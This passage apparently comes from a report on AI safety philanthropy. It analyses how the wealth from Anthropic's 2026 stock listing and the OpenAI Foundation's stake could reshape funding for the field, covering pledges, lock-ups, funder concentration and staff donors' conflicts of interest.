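The totals for 2026 probably include little from the people who became rich through Anthropic's stock market listing, because the listing came so late in the year. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). The company, its founders and its staff have promised shares to good causes. The foundation that controls OpenAI owns about a quarter of OpenAI. If even a small part of this wealth goes to AI safety, Coefficient Giving could cease to be the dominant funder.

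### Who has promised what

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their shares in the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that they together held about 1.69 billion shares. The pledged shares are worth $112 billion at the listing price. Sataua's estimate of nearly $80 billion uses the price from Anthropic's last private funding round, about $59 a share.

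Staff can donate shares too, and Anthropic gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. About half of its employees take part. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion more. TechCrunch used a share price of $95. At $83, the gifts and matches would total about $66 billion.

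Anthropic's own contribution is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approved. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. According to Faisal, Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into the fund, worth about $70 billion at the listing price.

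Anthropic says the fund and the earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares. The separate estimates add up to about 3 billion of its 16.9 billion shares, or 18%, which is consistent with the company's figure.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board, holds 26% of OpenAI. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) valued this stake at about $220 billion in May, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $850 billion. Olson valued the stake at about $130 billion in October, which implies $500 billion for the company, but was probably using an older valuation.

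### From a pledge to a grant

Nonprofits can't pay salaries with these shares until the owner gives up the right to take them back, someone sells them, and someone decides on a grant.

| Source | Value | Legally committed? | When can the shares be sold? | Announced for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn | No | By November 2027 | Nothing |
| Anthropic's staff, with matches | $66bn | Once a charity owns the shares | Mostly from spring 2027 | Not known |
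| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Partly, since Anthropic owns the fund | Not stated | Nothing |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | Yes, a nonprofit owns the shares | Not stated | More than $130m for "AI resilience" |

Anthropic's filing for the listing described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and left the timing and recipients open. A charity can sometimes enforce a promise in court, especially if the charity has spent money relying on it, but the founders haven't named a charity that could sue. They could bind themselves by transferring shares to a foundation or signing an agreement with one.

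Anthropic's founders could give away most of their shares without losing control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives 50.1% of the general shareholder vote to a company that the founders own together, whatever happens to their other shares. According to Sataua, each founder can give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast those votes. But *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Benjamin Soskis, who studies philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

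Faisal calls the Public Benefit Fund the most concrete of the three Anthropic promises. The fund is the most concrete in its number of shares, but Anthropic wholly owns it, so no independent charity has received anything. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom it would support.

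Many staff will probably use donor-advised funds, which Anthropic offers through companies such as Daffy. The employee gives shares to a charity that runs the fund, gets the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. The employee can't take the shares back, but US law sets no deadline for the grants. Private foundations, by contrast, must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. Shares in a donor-advised fund therefore have to go to charity eventually, but possibly not for decades and possibly not to AI safety.

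### When people can sell

Insiders at a newly listed company usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they can't sell their shares, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Anthropic is ending its lock-up in stages.

On the first day of trading, current and former staff, consultants and directors, excluding the founders, could sell up to about 316 million shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that these sales were capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four more releases between 15 December and 2 February, totalling about 1.3 billion shares from various holders. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Pollard says many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The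 founders may have to wait a year.

If the 316 million shares in the first release were the full 10%, the group owns about 3.2 billion shares, worth more than $260 billion at the listing price, and its members could have sold $26 billion worth on the first day. Nobody has reported how much they sold.

The founders also have some cash already, because each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million. Together they received almost $2 billion before tax, slightly more than the total funding expected for AI safety in 2026. They haven't said how much of it they will give away.

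### How little anyone knows about AI safety's share

Anthropic's announced gifts so far are for purposes other than AI safety. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career people at nonprofits, and $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The US Treasury secretary said that one founder would soon make a large gift to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

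The Public Benefit Fund seems unlikely to fund safety groups. When Anthropic announced the fund, it said its safety and interpretability research would stay inside the company because that work also has commercial value. It suggested that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers harmed by AI. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund could still make a grant to an independent safety group, but Anthropic did not promise one in the announcement.

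The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million in grants for AI resilience is at least relevant to AI safety, though some of it may not meet other funders' definitions of the field. The grants equal only about 0.06% of the foundation's $220 billion stake in OpenAI.

### Ransohoff's estimate

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that wealth from leading American AI companies would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would mean $37 billion in annual donations. The OpenAI Foundation's stake accounts for about $220 billion of the assets, and the remaining $150 billion or so presumably comes mostly from Anthropic's founders and staff.

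Berger told Smith that spending on this scale would equal that of four or five Gates Foundations but would still be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

The estimate is very sensitive to both the spending rate and the companies' value:

| Value of both companies | Assets | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $185bn | $9bn | $19bn | $37bn |
| Stays the same | $370bn | $19bn | $37bn | $74bn |
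| Doubles | $740bn | $37bn | $74bn | $148bn |

The highest figure is 16 times the lowest, and none of these cases is absurd. A respondent in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepted 10% as a reasonable guess but warned that everything depended on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies. The respondent also thought the early years were especially hard to predict.

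Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed the next day at $88.30. The drop reduced the value of the founders' pledge by about $31 billion, equal to 17 years of AI safety funding at the 2026 rate.

At the listing price, and including the new Public Benefit Fund, the Anthropic total rises to about $248 billion. Adding the OpenAI Foundation brings the combined total to $468 billion, or $47 billion a year at a 10% spending rate. However, the founders can still cancel almost a quarter of the combined total, and Anthropic controls another 15% through its fund.

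How fast the donors will spend is also uncertain. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects younger donors to give quickly because they already see what AI is doing. He has a business interest in saying so, but people who expect AI to transform the world soon plausibly won't want to wait 30 years. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard, however, that finding good uses for this much money is hard. AI safety's shortage of experienced grantmakers makes that a serious obstacle.

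The share that donors spend on AI safety matters at least as much to safety groups. One percent of $37 billion is $370 million a year, which would exceed the expected 2026 giving of every AI safety funder except Coefficient Giving. Five percent is $1.85 billion, enough to double the field's funding. There is no good evidence yet for either percentage.

### Thousands of donors, but how many opinions?

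Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them donate, AI safety could gain more than 2,500 potential funders, though most may prefer to fund global health, animal welfare or other causes.

If 1,000 employees each gave $1 million a year to AI safety on top of the bulletin's 2026 totals, the effective number of funders, counted by donor, would rise from 3.0 to 7.2, and Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 54% to 35%. Small donors barely affected this number in earlier years, but in this scenario they would provide over a third of the money.

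The result changes if the count is of the people who choose the grants:

| How the employees choose | Effective number of choosers |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 7.2 |
| Coefficient Giving's advice determines half of the money | 3.4 |
| Coefficient Giving's advice determines all of it | 2.0 |

In the last case, a thousand new donors would leave the field's choices more concentrated than before they arrived.

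Nobody knows which case will come closest. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two organisations that people expect to handle most of the new money, along with the OpenAI Foundation. Berger told him that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, since the donors were individuals making their own decisions. In July, Berger had said he saw plenty of room for other organisations and didn't expect his own to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Something like the middle case seems more likely than the first, because so few people advise on AI safety grants full-time.

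Anthropic's matching rules also give its earlier staff more say over where the money goes. Matches of $53 billion on $23 billion in pledges average 2.3 to 1. Longer-serving staff are matched three to one and others one to one, so the longer-serving staff must have pledged about 65% of the shares. If each match goes wherever the employee's own gift goes, they will direct about 79% of the combined money. They joined a much smaller company and are probably more alike in their views than the present workforce.

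If the OpenAI Foundation spent 10% of its stake each year and put 5% of that into AI safety, it would give $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving. The effective number of funders would rise only to 3.2, because one very large funder would have joined another. But groups too big for the smaller funders to support, such as Epoch AI, would have a second place to ask for tens of millions of dollars.

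The two organisations are connected, though. The foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on using AI against disease, and Berger says the two share notes and overlap in several areas, including AI resilience. A group turned down by one may find people with similar training at the other.

### Wealth in two companies

Nearly all of this new money depends on Anthropic or OpenAI, however many people give it. If each company's shares count as one asset, the $248 billion and $220 billion give an effective number of assets of almost exactly 2. That number would be closer to 1 if AI shares fell generally, because both companies would probably lose value together.

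The Public Benefit Fund's rules make its value even more sensitive to Anthropic's success. If the baseline is $1.5 trillion, the fund starts with $75 billion. If the company's value then doubles and the board approves two additions, the fund will own 9% of a $3 trillion company, or $270 billion, which is 3.6 times its starting value.

Some older funders are exposed to the same risk. Tallinn and Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, were both early investors in Anthropic. Neither sold any shares in the listing. Existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement, and the seven founders' sales account for all of them. Tallinn and Macroscopic could have sold some shares earlier in private deals, so it isn't clear how much of their stakes they still hold.

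Wealth from AI companies also includes the stakes held by Good Ventures and the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and SFF together account for about 76% of the AI safety money expected in 2026. The share that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI is lower, because these donors have other assets and Coefficient Giving also advises people with no AI shares. Still, groups that have taken care to find four funders may be less protected against a crash in AI company valuations than they think.

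Anthropic has little in common with FTX, since its shares trade publicly and its finances are open to inspection. But a group that hires in anticipation of money from a revocable pledge, or from shares the donor can't yet sell, could still end up with more staff than it can pay, as in 2022.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expected midsize donors to have an outsized role in animal advocacy. In AI safety, a few dozen people giving $500,000 each could help small groups a lot, even if they hardly changed how concentrated the field's funding is.

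### Will staff pay for criticism of their employer?

Some of Anthropic's staff are likely to support work that established funders avoid. They have their own politics and ideas about AI, and they don't need a board's approval to donate. Some know the company's weaknesses better than any outside grantmaker could. Donor-advised funds also let people give anonymously, which helps those who would rather not explain a donation to colleagues. A handful of interested donors would be enough to transform the finances of, for example, grassroots campaigning.

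People who think nobody should build frontier AI are unlikely to take a job at Anthropic. Those who join will more often believe that a careful company can make the technology safer by helping to develop it, and that technical research is the best use of extra money. Their donations could be sincere and still favour Anthropic's approach.

They also have a financial interest. On the figures above, the pledged shares are only about 8% of what current and former staff, consultants and directors hold, so most will keep far more than they give. If an unflattering safety test lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, an employee who kept $5 million in shares would lose $50,000, which a rich person who cares about safety might easily accept. If a successful campaign for a pause halved the company's value, the same employee would lose $2.5 million. Self-interest therefore gives staff much more reason to avoid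 funding pause campaigns than critical research, and pause campaigns already have the fewest funders.

Berger said Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" when asked about the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and said his organisation didn't have the same personal stake in it. He may well be right, but his answer covers only that rivalry. If Anthropic staff become a large share of his donors, he will need to keep them happy too. A funder that is neutral between two AI companies can still be reluctant to back people who want both of them to stop.

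The grants will be the most useful early evidence. If staff donations in 2027 go mainly to groups that Coefficient Giving already supports, the field will have more money and be less vulnerable to losing one donor, but it will have gained few new opinions about what to fund. Grants to projects that Coefficient Giving has turned down would show more independence. Anonymous giving will make this harder to check.

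METR and other evaluators that refuse donations from AI companies' staff could still benefit indirectly. If staff donations cover more of other groups' costs, donors without ties to AI companies will have more to give to these evaluators.
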